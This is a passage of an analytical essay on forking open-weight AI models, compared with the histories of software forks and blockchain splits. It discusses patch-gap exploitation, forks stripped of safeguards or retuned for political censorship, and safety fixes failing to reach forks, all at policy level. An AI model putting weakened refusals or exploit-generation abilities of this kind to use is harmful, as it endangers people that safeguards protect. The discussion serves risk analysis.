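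That may be getting harder. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The flaws were already public, so a strict marginal-risk analysis might discount them. But a defense that used to be good enough no longer is if attackers can cheaply exploit a fix before it reaches users.

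The damage is hard to predict, as a dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows. When Anthropic announced the closed model in April 2026, it warned that the spread of similar hacking abilities could have severe consequences for economies and national security. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert later argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and that little seemed to have changed even though its weights had been public for over a month. He concluded that an open Mythos would have sped up existing trends without causing a new kind of disaster.

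A wave of serious software vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for what is coming. His comparison also may not fully test the prediction, because GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. A month is also a short time to judge a model release that nobody can reverse.

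The marginal-risk reply may be harder to defend in biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models would help people make biological weapons. The companies responded with stronger security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. If open models reach the same level in biology, anyone who downloads one will have that ability without most of those protections. Judging by general test scores, this could happen within a year of the closed models, although AISI warns against generalising from its hacking results to other fields.

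As models become more capable, some releases therefore matter much more than others. The first open model to provide a dangerous ability has a high marginal risk, because people cannot get the same help from a search engine or an earlier open model. Later models with the same ability add less risk. This favors the cautious version of Seger and colleagues' proposal, in which developers hold back a model that introduces such an ability until defenses are adequate, and publish the rest.

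Such a policy would work only if nearly every leading open-weight developer took part. If one company withholds a model, it delays access only until another publishes something similar. According to Raschka's figures, even if all American developers had agreed to withhold their models, the best open model of December 2026 would still have been available, because a Chinese company made it.

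## What became of forked software projects

Programmers have been forking one another's projects for decades, so software offers the longest record of what happens when people can copy a project and leave. Two large studies found that at least one of the two projects usually stops eventually, and it is often the original. This pattern of succession was more common than either the lasting variety that supporters of forking hope for or the fragmentation that critics expect, in which rival projects divide a limited supply of volunteers, repeat each other's work and confuse users.

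### How often forks survive

To study well-known forks, Robles and González-Barahona searched the English Wikipedia in August 2011, went through about 1,500 pages by hand and identified 220 cases, from web servers to games. They looked up when and why each fork began and what became of the fork and the original project. They counted a project as alive if it had shown any activity since mid-2010.

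The programmer David Wheeler guessed that most forks die, because announcing a fork is easy and keeping it going is hard. Robles and González-Barahona found that the original had died in 65 cases and the fork in 30. (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner swap these two figures when they cite the study.) But 44 of the 65 originals had already stopped, or seemed about to, when the fork began. Excluding those, 21 originals died compared with 30 forks, so a fork of a working project was somewhat more likely to die than the original.

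Eight years later, Zhou and colleagues searched far more widely. Their program searched the 47 million forks on GitHub for signs of independent development, such as a new name, more than a year of activity or contributions from outsiders. It discarded forks that fewer than three users had starred to show interest, and identified the 15,306 hard forks mentioned earlier. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and judged that 14 were not hard forks.

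| Outcome | Notable forks, 2011 | Hard forks on GitHub, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects stay active | 43.6% | 8.8% |
| Fork outlasts the original | 29.8% | 47.6% |
| Fork dies or fades | 13.8% | 43.6% |
| Both die | 8.7% | not counted separately |
| Fork merges back | 3.2% | not counted separately |

The 43.6 percent figure in the older study is the share of forks in which both projects survived, while the same figure in the newer study is the share in which the fork faded.

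The studies differ so much partly because they sampled different projects. A fork that ends after six months rarely appears on Wikipedia, whereas the GitHub sample includes many small projects that one person started and dropped. Robles and González-Barahona also counted only forks with a new name and a separate community, but only about 36 percent of the hard forks on GitHub had changed their name. By 2019 forking took a single click, so many people ended up running a separate project that they had never planned to maintain.

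Even the 8.8 percent figure overstates coexistence, because 576 of the 1,355 forks it represents revived an abandoned project whose original stayed inactive. Both projects were active in only 779 cases, or 5.1 percent. Zhou and colleagues also counted a revival as successful once it had been active for more than two quarters of a year, which is a short time for a software project.

The older study is therefore a better guide for a group planning a serious rival with its own name and organization. The newer study better describes people who modify a copy and publish it, which is what most people who fork AI models do.

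Forking may still help software last. *Forking as a Tool for Software Sustainability*, an analysis of 9,118 GitHub projects, found that projects with forks stayed active longer on average than those without. But a popular project attracts both forks and volunteers, so the forks may not be why it stayed active.

### Three splits with different endings

#### io.js rejoined Node.js

Node.js lets programmers run JavaScript on servers. The company Joyent bought its copyright and trademark in 2010, and by 2014 many of the main programmers wanted to move the project to a neutral foundation where contributors would make decisions by consensus. Six of the eight leading contributors sat on the committee behind this effort, according to *Io.js* (2014), a participant's account. Joyent objected that a public copy called "node" would violate its trademark, so in November 2014 the programmer Fedor Indutny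 created a fork called io.js. The group hoped from the start to reunite the two projects.

io.js released a new version every week, and companies such as Uber and Microsoft began to support it, as InfoQ (2015) reported. In February 2015 Joyent announced plans for an independent foundation, and in May the io.js committee voted to join it. The Node.js Foundation (2015) released a version in September that combined the two projects' code.

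Mikeal Rogers, an organizer of the io.js fork, told Mobily in *Interview with Mikeal Rogers* that contributions had risen from a five-year low to a record within months. He also said that the fork's rules for sharing decisions became the basis for the merged project's rules. Rogers had an obvious interest in calling the fork a success. Joyent had set up an advisory board on the project's future before io.js existed, so the fork may have sped up a change that was already under way.

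Still, this is close to Fogel's argument that the threat of a fork makes leaders compromise. Joyent had good reason to compromise because most of the people who wrote its software were ready to work elsewhere.

#### LibreOffice displaced OpenOffice

LibreOffice overtook the office suite it was forked from. Saunders (2026), in *LibreOffice project and community recap*, reports that 297 developers made 11,676 changes to the code in the year to September 2026, and that version 26.8 passed one million downloads in its first week.

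The original is now called Apache OpenOffice and belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. A December 2024 report to the foundation's board described the project's activity as low. According to a later board report, 141 people had permission to change the code by July 2025, but the latest release dated from December 2023. LibreOffice's developers advise people not to use OpenOffice. In March 2025, OpenOffice had three security flaws more than a year old, according to heise online's *Because of security vulnerabilities*.

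Yet the code history of Apache OpenOffice shows small changes as late as January 2026. Both projects would count as alive by the standard Robles and González-Barahona used. Their 43.6 percent may therefore include other original projects that someone still maintains but most users have left.

LibreOffice, which began as a fork in protest against a company's control, now has its own dispute over who is in charge. In spring 2026 the nonprofit behind it, The Document Foundation, revoked the membership of about 30 people who work for or with Collabora, a company that develops the software. *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that the foundation called this necessary to keep its nonprofit status. In response, Collabora planned to build a separate, slimmed-down office suite and do less work on LibreOffice. According to Collabora's *TDF ejects its core developers*,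 seven of the ten most prolific core programmers in LibreOffice's history work for the company.

#### The BSD systems coexist

The BSD systems are operating systems descended from a version of Unix developed at the University of California, Berkeley. FreeBSD and NetBSD grew out of 386BSD in the early 1990s. OpenBSD split from NetBSD a few years later, after one developer fell out with the rest of the core team. All three still exist. Few well-known hard forks have left two healthy communities behind, and Zhou and colleagues call the BSD systems a prominent exception.

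NetBSD concentrates on running on many kinds of hardware and OpenBSD on security, so each offers its users something the other doesn't. That difference, more than any personal quarrel, has probably kept the two projects separate for three decades. LibreOffice and OpenOffice, by contrast, do much the same job, which makes it harder for both to attract enough developers.

### Why developers fork and rarely share their work

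Technical disagreements were the most common cause of the 220 notable forks, accounting for 27.3 percent. Another 20 percent continued a project that its developers had abandoned or seemed likely to abandon, and 13.2 percent came from people who wanted the community to have more say. Legal issues, including changes of license, accounted for 10.9 percent, companies' commercial plans for 9.1 percent, and disagreements within the development team for 7.3 percent. A few forks were experiments, and the researchers found no reason for the remaining tenth.

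These categories overlap. For example, some people forked the chat program Pidgin because its developers refused to let users resize the box they typed in. Robles and González-Barahona classified this as a technical fork, although they thought the disagreement was about more than the size of the box.

For *Variant Forks* (2022), Businge, Zerouali and colleagues asked 762 fork maintainers about the motives for forking, and 105 replied, each about a different fork. Many gave more than one motive. Of the 145 motives, 84 were technical, 34 concerned how leaders ran the original project, three were legal and 24 were of other kinds. Because the survey covered only cases in which both the fork and the original were still active, it can't show why forks fail or replace their originals.

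The technical motives included bug fixes, new features and different goals. Most complaints about leaders concerned slow replies or refusals. One maintainer offered a large change to the original project in February 2018. It drew 218 comments, but the project's owners had neither accepted nor rejected it by October 2021. A few people forked a project to adapt it to a local language or region, which is the survey's closest parallel to forking an AI model to change its values.

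In 72 percent of cases, none of the original project's developers helped maintain the fork during its first six months. About half of the maintainers said that the two projects had never discussed their direction. Some had offered changes and heard nothing back, while others had changed their fork so much that they had little left to share with the original. One group had forked a project because its maintainer ignored their bug fixes. The maintainer accepted the fixes about a month after the group followed up by email, and the group closed the fork.

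Other research also finds little sharing. An earlier study by Businge and others found that only about 11 percent of 10,979 pairs of originals and forks had exchanged code. Wilson (2023), in *Reuse and Maintenance Among Divergent Forks*, summarizes that study as finding that the projects mostly developed independently. Zhou and colleagues put the share at about 16 percent, which may be too low because their program excluded any fork that had sent 30 percent or more of its changes back. Several of the developers they interviewed wanted to merge with the original but had no concrete plans, and merging becomes harder as the two versions diverge.

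*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,820 active forks of popular GitHub projects. The median fork had offered only about 7 percent of its changes to the original project, even though the originals' developers accepted 90 percent of the offers they received. Many of the other changes made sense only in the fork, so keeping them there isn't always a loss. But in a sample of 5,000 rejected offers, almost a quarter duplicated or had been overtaken by someone else's work, while only 17.3 percent had any technical problem.

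When related projects don't share fixes, their users also remain exposed to known security flaws. Zhu and colleagues used software to find useful fixes that related projects had not adopted, then checked 153 security-related cases by hand. In 83 of them, the other project still had the outdated or vulnerable code. Because the software had picked out likely cases, this proportion can't be generalized to all security fixes.

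A fork can lose its maintainers while people still rely on it. A flaw in a family of programs for unpacking archive files affected tokio-tar, the most widely used fork, which in effect had no maintainer left and would not get a fix. Its users had to move to another fork that had the fix. Many didn't know that the software they relied on was no longer maintained.

### What carries over to AI models

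The work of maintenance limits how many software forks can last. A program depends on an operating system and other programs that keep changing, and attackers keep finding new flaws. Without updates, the program eventually stops working or becomes unsafe to use. That is why an office suite needs hundreds of developers and why two rival suites compete for them.

A model fork needs much less upkeep than a software fork, because its weights stay the same and will give much the same answers next year. People usually publish a model once and leave it alone. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71 percent of models on the site had fewer than five recorded changes. The median time between changes was 27 minutes, which suggests that many developers upload everything in one sitting. These figures are three years old and cover all kinds of models,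 including originals.

Fragmentation is less of a concern for models than for programs, because a small group can retune a model for its own language without drawing programmers away from the original or finding volunteers to maintain the fork for years. But a model stripped of its safeguards also needs little upkeep. It remains as dangerous as when it was published even if nobody maintains it, whereas an abandoned program gradually becomes useless.

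Model forks do become outdated in another way, because they lack information about events after their training and newer models soon outperform them. A community that wants to keep up has to repeat its fine-tuning on the next version of the original model. It can reuse its training examples, but it has to check the results again, and it depends on the original developer continuing to publish weights.

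Merging is also harder with weights than with code. A programmer who fixes a bug can send the original project a few changed lines, and its developers can read them before deciding whether to accept them. Fine-tuning may slightly change millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them whether the changes only made the model more polite or also weakened its refusals, so the developer would have to test the whole model. Averaging two models' weights works only if the models have the same structure, and it tends to blend their behavior when the developer may want just one improvement.

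The developer of a forked model could send its training examples, which people can read, back to the original's developer for use in the next version. Developers of forked software have far better tools for sharing work but rarely use them. Only seven of the notable software forks merged back, and in such cases one project's code often replaced the other's. We should expect even fewer merges among models.

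When developers fix a safety problem in the original, its forks need the fix too. In software, a fork's maintainer can often copy the fix, but many forks still lack it. People who fork a model would usually have to redo their fine-tuning on the corrected version.

The motives for forking also differ, since few software forks began with a moral disagreement. The closest category among the notable forks is disagreement within the development team, and those disputes were mainly about how to develop and run the project. The survey of maintainers lists no moral or political motives. We therefore can't infer from software history how long communities with different religions or politics would keep separate models going.

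The history of io.js suggests that some disputes are easier to settle than others. Its programmers returned to Node.js once they had a share in decisions about it. Speakers of a minority language could get a vote on how a shared model should behave and still be outvoted every time, so a vote would give them less reason to return, especially if their fork costs little to maintain.

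## What became of forked blockchains

Ethereum's 2016 split was one of the few software forks that began with a moral disagreement. Its community argued over whether to undo a theft, and the people who lost the argument kept a network of their own, which still has loyal supporters. Splitting off made them less secure, because a blockchain with few participants is easier to attack. Blockchains keep public ledgers and usually publish their code, so researchers can measure this loss of security and how long security fixes take to reach a fork. Delayed fixes are also a problem for AI models.

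### The theft that divided Ethereum

The DAO opened in April 2016 as a fund whose investors would vote on which Ethereum projects to support. It was a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. The journalist Laura Shin recounts in *'Will ETH Survive?'* that it raised $139 million, or nearly 15 percent of all ether, Ethereum's currency.

In June an attacker took about a third of the fund by exploiting "split", a function that let investors withdraw their money. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker called this function and then called it again from inside the first call, collecting the same ether many times over. The flaw was in the DAO's program, and Ethereum itself had worked as designed. The attacker had to wait several weeks before spending the ether, so others had time to debate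 what to do.

The argument over reversing the theft began within hours. Dino Mark, an Ethereum insider, told the operators of currency exchanges that the damage would be permanent without a reversal, and that ether's price would fall to 50 cents once the thief sold the stolen coins. He cited 2013, when Bitcoin's developers ended an accidental split by persuading operators to return to an older version of the software. Opponents replied that careless investors had trusted a bad contract and that Ethereum had not failed. Tristan D'Agosta of the exchange Poloniex thought traders were more likely to panic if they considered the ledger unreliable. Philip Potter of Bitfinex, another exchange, warned that a government could demand more reversals after seeing one.

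Potter's argument seems the strongest of these, because it applies no matter how deserving the victims are. Mark's precedent was weak because Bitcoin's developers had repaired a technical fault, whereas Ethereum's would be taking money from one account holder to repay others.

A group of friendly hackers named Robin Hood tried to steal the money back and partly succeeded, Fortune (2016) reported. A hard fork seemed to be the only way to recover the rest. Writing for the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit behind the project, Wilcke (2016) said in *To fork or not to fork* that no decision was the right one and left the choice to the community. Many people voted through Carbonvote, a poll that weights votes by how much currency each voter holds, as Liu, Lu and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance*. The fork won 87 percent of the vote, according to Futurism's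 *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*.

On July 20, 2016, the new rules moved about 12 million ether, including money that the friendly hackers had rescued, into a contract that repaid the DAO's investors. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85 percent of miners, who run the computers that add new blocks, had switched to the new version.

The dissenters' declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic (2016), called the poll unrepresentative and complained that its organizers had first described it as unofficial. It conceded that rescuing the investors "felt right" at first, but argued that people around the world have different laws, customs and beliefs, so "who is to say what is right and wrong?" The new community therefore allowed only technical changes to the rules and forbade anyone to reverse a transaction for any reason.

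Unusually for a disagreement over values, the dissenters wanted a network that made no moral judgments rather than one that reflected their own morality. But a rule that lets a thief keep $50 million has moral consequences, so they had still taken a side. Hartford's wish for a model with no values built in has the same problem, since a model that helps with every request also favors some people over others.

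### What the split did to the smaller network

Miners compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and whoever solves it first adds the next block and earns new coins. Ethereum adjusted the puzzle's difficulty so that a block appeared about every 14 seconds, but the difficulty could change only a little with each block. When most miners left the old network at once, those who stayed faced a puzzle whose difficulty had been set for a much larger group.

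Kiffer and colleagues ran computers on both the Ethereum and Ethereum Classic networks and compared nine months of blocks from each. They estimate that Ethereum Classic lost about 90 percent of its nodes, the computers that run it, immediately after the fork. It produced almost no blocks for most of a day, and the average wait between blocks rose above 1,200 seconds. The network took two days to return to its normal pace.

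The researchers inferred the loss of nodes from the fall in block production, so the 90 percent figure is an estimate of lost computing power. A wait of 1,200 seconds between blocks implies that little more than 1 percent of the original power remained at the worst point. Some miners apparently changed their minds soon afterward. Over the next two weeks, difficulty rose on Ethereum Classic and fell on Ethereum, almost in mirror image.

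The split also exposed users to a new kind of fraud, the replay attack, because their coins now existed on both networks and both accepted transactions in the same format. If a user paid a shop 3 coins on Ethereum after the fork, the shop could copy the signed payment to Ethereum Classic and collect 3 coins there as well.

Ethereum's developers could have prevented replays by changing the transaction format. Kiffer and colleagues write that few people expected the old network to survive, so the developers dealt with the problem only after it did. Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, advised users to move their coins into separate accounts on each network and encouraged the Ethereum Classic community to change its own transaction format. In their declaration, the dissenters accused the developers of deliberately leaving out the protection, which they said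 harmed exchanges and thousands of users.

Replays dropped after an initial spike, but hundreds a day still occurred the following spring, mostly transactions copied from Ethereum to Ethereum Classic. Not all were necessarily thefts, because some users may have wanted to make the same payment on both networks.

Ethereum Classic added replay protection through a hard fork in January 2017. Some miners were slow to accept it, and the network split for 3,583 blocks, or about 14 hours at 14 seconds per block, before the old version died out. A comparable Ethereum upgrade the previous November had caused a split of only 86 blocks, or about 20 minutes. Kiffer and colleagues think Ethereum Classic's split lasted longer because its network was smaller, so any group of holdouts made up a larger share of it.

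### Majority attacks

Miners sometimes produce competing versions of the ledger, and the network accepts the one that took the most computing work. Anyone with more than half the computing power can exploit this rule. The attacker sends coins to an exchange, sells them and withdraws the money, while secretly building a longer version of the ledger without that payment. When the attacker publishes this version, the network adopts it. The attacker then has both the coins and the money, which is known as double-spending.

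The cost of such an attack depends on how much honest miners are using, and miners follow money. If they can move freely between two networks, they will do so until a machine earns about the same on either one. In that case

H_small / H_large = V_small / V_large,

where H is a network's computing power and V is the value of the coins it pays miners per hour. Kiffer and colleagues found almost identical earnings on the two Ethereum networks, so the formula describes them well. If the smaller network pays a tenth as much, it attracts a tenth of the computing power. Miners with just over 10 percent of the larger network's power could then switch to the smaller one and overpower everyone on it.

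Attackers did overpower Ethereum Classic. In January 2019, the exchange Coinbase found double-spends totaling 219,500 coins, worth about $1.1 million, and suspended its dealings in the currency, according to FinTech Futures' *Ethereum Classic trading frozen due to double spend drama*.

In the summer of 2020, attackers rewrote Ethereum Classic's history for profit three more times in about a month, even though its community had left Ethereum so that nobody could do this. CoinDesk reported that the analytics company Bitquery estimated the first attacker double-spent about $5.6 million worth of coins after paying about $204,000 for computing power. The network's computing power fell by nearly 20 percent within days, which would have made another attack cheaper. The first two attacks replaced 3,693 and about 4,000 blocks, and the third replaced more than 7,000, according to The Block's *Ethereum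 Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020). The third attack therefore replaced more than a day of payments that people had good reason to consider final.

Ethereum Classic survived, and it no longer competes with Ethereum for computing power because Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022. Its supporters still defend their 2016 decision to keep the original chain. In *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, Burns (2025) calls the principle behind it "a moral commitment to the permanence of truth". An essay by a founding member is better evidence of loyalty than of a healthy network. Still, people have kept this fork running on principle for about a decade, despite repeated attacks. Communities with strong religious or political convictions might be at least as persistent with a model fork, which costs far less to maintain.

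### Bitcoin Cash and Hive

Bitcoin split in the summer of 2017 after a long dispute over how to handle more payments. Most of the network adopted a soft fork named segregated witness, and opponents created Bitcoin Cash in response, as Notland, Nowostawski and Li (2023) recount in *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution*. The opponents wanted lower fees and faster payments, and chose larger blocks to get them. Bitcoin Cash came to allow blocks of 32 megabytes, compared with 1 megabyte on the original network. Its developers expected both networks to last, so they built in replay protection from the start.

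Some Bitcoin Cash users later wanted even larger blocks and split off Bitcoin SV, which raised the limit to 128 megabytes. In September 2021, Bitcoin was worth about $750 billion, Bitcoin Cash $12 billion and Bitcoin SV $3.2 billion, according to *BlockScope* (Yi, Fang and colleagues, 2022). The forks were worth 1.6 percent and 0.4 percent as much as Bitcoin. All three use similar mining machines, so by the formula above both forks were far easier to attack.

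Notland and colleagues studied 34 rule changes in Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash. They found that developers can write a new rule, but it takes effect only if miners and users adopt it. Dissenters who start a fork also depend on others, since they need miners to protect it and buyers to give its coins a price.

Hive split from Steem, a blockchain for blogging, after a dispute over who controlled Steem. Steem's users elected its operators, with votes in proportion to the coins they held. In early 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem's main website, along with its large holding of coins. The operators froze those coins to keep Sun from controlling the elections. Several exchanges then voted with their customers' coins, and Sun's candidates replaced the operators. In March, Sun's opponents copied the ledger to a new blockchain, Hive, and left out the company's coins.

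Hive comes close to Fogel's image of subjects who copy the whole country and leave the queen behind. Users kept their posts and balances, and many of them left the old network, which Sun kept. Hive also avoided the mining problem because elected operators add its blocks, but it still needed enough people to treat its coins as money.

### How long security fixes take to reach forks

Developers created many currencies by copying Bitcoin's program but not its ledger. These currencies have separate networks and coins, but they inherit the program's flaws, and their developers have to adopt each fix themselves.

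*Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2022) measures how long 47 changes to Bitcoin's program, most of them security fixes, took to reach five currencies forked from it. Programmers often import fixes in a way that overwrites the dates, so the researchers recovered the dates from GitHub's logs. They made three estimates of each delay and used the shortest.

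| Currency | Fixes found | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Litecoin | 41 of 42 | 115 days |
| Dogecoin | 23 of 28 | 185 days |
| Dash | 21 of 28 | 188 days |
| Monacoin | 26 of 28 | 503 days |
| DigiByte | 25 of 28 | 520 days |

Litecoin is the oldest of the five, so more of the fixes were relevant to it. Across the 28 fixes relevant to all five currencies, its average delay was 124 days, still the shortest. The averages leave out fixes that the researchers never found in a fork, which understates Dash's delays the most. Monacoin had the longest delay, taking 1,092 days to adopt a defense against an attack that could stop nodes from receiving new blocks.

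For example, in September 2017, Bitcoin's developers fixed a flaw that could let an attacker run programs on some users' computers. They kept the flaw secret until June 2019 to give everyone time to update. Four of the five currencies took between 91 and 151 days to adopt the fix. Dash adopted it in November 2019, about two years after Bitcoin and five months after the flaw became public. The researchers know of no attack that used the flaw.

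In September 2018, Bitcoin's developers fixed a flaw that could have let attackers create coins from nothing, but some other currencies with the same flaw were slower to fix it. Eight days later, someone used it to steal 235 million coins, worth about $15,000, from a small currency named Pigeoncoin, whose developers added the fix the next day. *CoinWatch* (Hum, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found the flaw in 31 currencies in October 2018, and four of them still had it in June 2020.

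In *CoinWatch*, Hum and colleagues searched 1,094 currencies for four known flaws and found 786 vulnerabilities across 384 currencies. One flaw appeared in 31 currencies, two appeared in 377 each and the last appeared in one. The two most common flaws, which account for nearly all the cases, are in the same alert system. The figure 786 is easy to misquote because the paper also gives it as the number of vulnerable projects and the number of currencies descended from Bitcoin, but the detailed results support it only as a count of vulnerabilities. The search detected only exact copies of the faulty code, so it probably missed some modified ones.

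Yi and colleagues also looked for modified copies. They checked 11 forks of Bitcoin's program for 32 flaws and five forks of Ethereum's for six. Their software found 101 unreported, unfixed flaws in 13 of the 16 forks, and the researchers found nine more by hand. The Bitcoin forks had fixed 119 flaws and left 104 unfixed, so they had missed almost half of the fixes they needed. The Ethereum forks had missed six of the 25 they needed.

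A high market value didn't guarantee that a fork was well maintained. Dogecoin was worth more than $42 billion in September 2021, yet it had fixed only one of the flaws and still had 16. Its developers quickly fixed 11 of these after Yi and colleagues reported them. By July 2022, developers across all the forks had fixed 30 of the 110 flaws and had not replied to reports of 32.

The two studies of delay disagree about individual currencies. Andreina and colleagues rank DigiByte last, whereas Yi and colleagues found that only DigiByte kept pace with Bitcoin's releases. This may be partly because DigiByte's delays shortened over the years and Yi and colleagues mostly examined recent fixes. Andreina and colleagues' method can also miss a fix that a fork's developers wrote themselves and instead record the later date when they imported Bitcoin's version. Andreina and colleagues put DigiByte's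 delay for the coin-creation flaw at 155 days, but Hum and colleagues found that DigiByte had fixed it in the same month as Bitcoin. But DigiByte's good result covers only the fixes it adopted. It still had 11 unfixed flaws, and its developers didn't reply to any of the reports.

For Dash, the disagreement is reversed. Yi and colleagues found that it released most of its fixes more than 800 days late, compared with the average of 188 days in the table. They measured when users could install a finished version, whereas Andreina and colleagues often measured when a fix first entered the code. Users remain exposed until they can install the fix, and many wait even longer to install it. Hum and colleagues cite an estimate that, a year after Bitcoin's developers disclosed the coin-creation flaw, less than a third of Bitcoin's own nodes had the fix.

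Copying every update promptly isn't a complete solution, because updates can introduce flaws. Of the 110 flaws, 41 dated from the original fork, 25 arrived later when developers imported faulty updates from upstream, and 44 came from combinations of changes. A few forks avoided one serious flaw because they had never imported the code that caused it.

### Small model forks and late fixes

A model fork doesn't need miners, an exchange, a majority in a poll or even other users to work. If twelve people download a model that works in their language, it answers them as well as it would answer a million, and no rival can outvote them and change its answers. Popularity still helps in smaller ways, since more users will find more faults and write more software for the model.

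Splitting from a blockchain makes dissenters' money less safe, which gives them a strong reason to compromise. People who dislike a model's values have little to lose by forking it, which is good for small communities but also removes a restraint on forks that strip out safeguards. The rarity of lasting blockchain splits is therefore weak evidence of how many model forks to expect.

The problem with fixes does carry over to AI models, since correcting the original doesn't correct its forks. A fork in a minority language might keep recommending a dangerous dose of a common medicine long after the original's developer has fixed the error. The people who depend on the fork may be those least able to switch, because the original works poorly in their language.

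Delays will probably be longer for models than for currencies. Currency developers had money at stake, public lists of known flaws, and often fixes they could copy line by line, yet they still took months or years. Most people who publish a model have less reason to return to it. Faulty forks would also be harder to identify, because researchers would have to test each model's answers, whereas Yi and colleagues could search a program's code for the faulty lines.

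The currency studies apply only to faults that everyone wants to fix. Pigeoncoin's developers acted within a day of the theft because their own users had lost money. If a developer strengthens a model's refusal to help with weapons, older forks may never receive the change, because their users may see no benefit to themselves and anyone who wants that help will prefer the old version.

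## Model forks made for other values and languages

A model fork can last with a few users and almost no upkeep, so forking could have produced thousands of models with distinct values. Developers have retuned some models for other political views and others for regional languages. Companies and publicly funded institutes made the best-known of these forks. Their tests mostly cover language, knowledge and willingness to answer, so they reveal little about a model's values.

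Some national models are trained from scratch rather than forked. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus this way, so it has no upstream model to inherit behaviour from. This approach gives a country control over every stage of training, but it costs much more than forking.

### One Chinese model retuned in opposite directions

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 refused many questions about Chinese politics or answered them with the government's position. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) traces this censorship to filters on DeepSeek's servers, which interrupt or overwrite answers in the official app, and to training, which put other refusals into the weights, where they remain in downloaded copies.

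Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 within weeks to remove those refusals and named its fork R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Experts picked about 300 topics that China censors, and the company collected some 40,000 prompts about them for training, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" on the fork's Hugging Face page, *R1 1776*. It tested the fork on more than 1,000 prompts in several languages, and human annotators and AI models judged whether the fork evaded them. The company reports that the fork is as good as R1 at math and reasoning.

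That test can show that the fork answers the questions, but not that its answers are unbiased. A model that defended every American policy at length would also pass.

Microsoft retuned R1 too. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on about 350,000 examples covering blocked topics and 110,000 covering safety. On 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, Microsoft's fork answered 99.3 percent and R1 1776 99.1 percent. In Microsoft's tests, its fork also produced at most half as much harmful content as either R1 or R1 1776. The fork also became stricter about copyright, declining to print the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man", which both other models tried to reproduce.

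Huawei and Zhejiang University retuned R1 in the opposite direction, to comply with Chinese regulators' requirement that public AI models reflect "socialist values", Baptista reported for Reuters. Huawei said the fork was nearly 100 percent successful at avoiding harmful speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content, but 40 percent successful when users disguised their requests. Because each figure combines all three categories, readers can't separate the fork's success at protecting people from its success at protecting a government.

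These forks are the clearest evidence that forking can produce models with opposing politics, but the two American forks may not differ much from each other. Microsoft published answers from R1 and both American forks to a question about the pros and cons of population control. R1 praised the Chinese government's policies. Both forks listed advantages and disadvantages, began with the same three advantages in the same order, and gave China's one-child policy as an example of coercion. Microsoft chose the question, and it is only one, so the answers are weak evidence of how similar the forks are.

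Retuning can also be partly reversed when a model is compressed. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller version of R1 1776, which Perplexity had made from DeepSeek's fork of Meta's Llama. The uncompressed model discussed topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, but a compressed copy refused many of them again. So did the version that Perplexity offered to other developers until April 2025. Compression, which usually counts as mere redistribution, had in this case brought back some of the values that the fork's makers had tried to remove. Perplexity's fixed set of test prompts had not revealed the problem.

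It is hard to tell who uses these models. Perplexity's page for the full-size R1 1776 showed 57,030 downloads in a month and 25 derived models, 12 of them compressed copies, but download counts don't show whether anyone wanted the fork for its politics. The full-size model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people can use it only if a company hosts it. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hosted models, no company has offered Microsoft's fork since December 12, 2025, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*. Its weights remain available, but running them takes a powerful server.

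### SEA-LION and the languages of Southeast Asia

AI Singapore, a national program, makes the SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network) family of models. *SEA-LION*, the paper on version 3, describes models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma that support 11 languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Tamil. Version 4 came out in late 2025 in two editions, one built on Gemma 3 and the other on Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the Qwen edition was trained on another 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Southeast Asian languages. Alibaba had trained the original on 36 trillion tokens, so the regional text added about 0.3 percent to its training data.

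Forking lets AI Singapore take its data and tests to whichever open model is best at the time, so no single developer can hold the project back. The project has already changed upstream models this way.

AI Singapore's staff decided what SEA-LION should learn, with some help from native speakers of its languages. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, an account of the Gemma edition, explains that an AI model and simple rules filtered out low-quality and toxic text, while native speakers checked small batches early on and later evaluated the model. Good example conversations are scarce in many of these languages, so the team used AI to generate much of the later training material.

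The newest edition, from May 2026, relies even more on other models. AI Singapore trained it to imitate a much larger Qwen model (a technique called distillation) and then merged models. Imitation may pass on the larger model's judgments along with its fluency, so a Southeast Asian fork could handle a territorial dispute in the South China Sea much as Qwen does, though AI Singapore's tests don't cover this.

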